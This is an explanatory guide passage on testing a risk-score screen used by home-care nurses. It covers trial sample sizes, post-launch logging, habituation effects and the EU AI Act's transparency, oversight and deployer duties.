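Suppose nurses choose correctly 60% of the time with one screen, and an improvement to 66% would justify switching to another. The usual formula for the number of decisions in each arm is:

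n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.66 and p is their average, 0.63. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The required sample is about 1,015 decisions per arm.

That would be enough if every decision came from a different nurse. Decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar, so each extra one adds less information. If every nurse makes m decisions with a correlation of r between them, the team has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 decisions per nurse and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the team needs about 1,980 decisions, or 99 nurses, per arm, and 396 nurses for all four arms.

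Adding decisions per nurse helps less than adding nurses. With 40 decisions per nurse, each arm needs 75 nurses, and no number of decisions brings that below 51. Dividing the 5% significance level among three planned comparisons, to limit false positives, raises the requirement from 99 nurses per arm to about 132. If only an improvement to 70% would matter, 35 nurses per arm are enough.

Most agencies don't have 396 nurses to test with. Several agencies could run the test together, or each nurse could use all four screens on different cases, in random order, though habits from one screen may carry over to the next. A small agency can at least hold a trial session with ten nurses to find out whether they misread the screen. If a quarter of nurses would mistake the 52 for a probability, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten will do so.

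### What to log after launch

The software should record the model version, what the screen showed, what the nurse opened, whom she visited, any rating she corrected, and her reason for any override. Most patterns in such a log have more than one explanation.

| Pattern | Possible meanings | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | The order is good, or nurses have stopped checking it | Whether they override when a reviewer finds the rating wrong |
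| Many overrides for the same reason | The tool lacks an indicator | Whether the team can add it |
| Nobody opens the records behind a rating | The main screen is enough, or nurses lack time | Whether nurses miss errors that the records would reveal |
| Visits jump from 30% at a total of 49 to 80% at 50 | The label "high" is making the decision | Whether patients on either side differ in need |
| Corrected ratings cluster at 80 and few are 78 or 79 | Nurses pick the number that triggers a phone call | Whether the rule for calls is too strict |

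An agency that uses override counts to judge its staff will probably get fewer overrides, including fewer of the useful ones.

The log can also show which weights nurses seem to apply. For each pair of patients, the team takes the difference between them on each rating and fits:

log-odds of visiting the first patient first = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃

If the fitted values of b are 0.06 for falls, 0.02 for medication errors and 0.02 for nutrition, dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The agency's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so nurses seem to give falls more weight, and medication errors less, than the agency intended. The red cell may be drawing their attention, or patients with high fall ratings may have other problems that nurses learn about from the referral. Nurses who follow the total will reproduce the agency's weights even if they disagree with them, so the most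 informative pairs are those in which nurses overrode the order.

Testing whether a score sways people is harder in live use, because it would be wrong to deliberately show some patients' nurses a worse score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a method that avoids this problem, used in admissions at a selective US college. The method uses two models, neither known to be inferior, that sometimes give the same applicant different scores, and randomly selects which score the application reader sees. An agency with two equally good fall models could do the same.

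### Effects that change with use

A nurse may respond to the display differently in its sixth month of use than in its first. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed this possibility. They propose a trial in which some users always have the tool, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. The results below are invented and are for month six.

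| Group of nurses | Good decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 60% |
| Got it this month | 68% |
| Have had it since month one | 64% |
| Had it from month one and lost it this month | 57% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 8 points. Habituation, the change that comes with repeated use, reduces it by 4, leaving an overall gain of 4. A trial with only the first and third groups would show the gain of 4 but not the earlier gain of 8, so the agency might replace a good model when the problem was that nurses had grown tired of its alerts. The last row shows what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, a loss of 3 points compared with nurses who never had the tool. This loss would matter whenever the system was down.

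Many trials instead show each user the tool for a random selection of cases. But a nurse who comes to depend on the tool may do worse without it than a nurse who never had it, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. Wang and Baiocchi's design avoids this bias, but its estimates are less precise, so it needs more users. An agency too small for that design can introduce the screen to one team at a time, in random order. In teams that don't have it yet, the software should compute and record the scores without showing them, so the agency can later compare the same kinds of case with and without the screen.

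### What the EU AI Act requires of the output

The Act's strictest rules for decision-support tools apply to those it classes as high-risk, which include software for sifting CVs. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect a tool's classification under the European Commission's guidelines, so a tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the decision. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

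Under the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover:

- the intended purpose;
- the expected accuracy, how the provider measured it and what could change it;
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people;
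- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output.

These instructions go to the agency, and Article 13 doesn't require any of this to appear on the nurse's screen.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, according to the European Commission's page. Neither article prescribes one score or several indicators, or requires a margin of error on the screen. But a "52" with no explanation of what it measures would be hard to defend under either. A test in which nurses read the screen correctly would be good evidence that a provider has met the requirement on interpretation.

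The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
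| Already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| The same, but intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A provider that replaces a single score with three ratings after the relevant date should check whether the new screen counts as a significant change.

The deployer's duties start on the same dates. *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system in use, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An agency that wants to compare a nurse's first month with her twelfth will need to keep the logs longer, within the limits of data-protection law. If the agency is the nurse's employer, it must tell her and the workers' representatives about a high-risk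 system before using it at work. That is also a good time to explain what the log records and who will read it.
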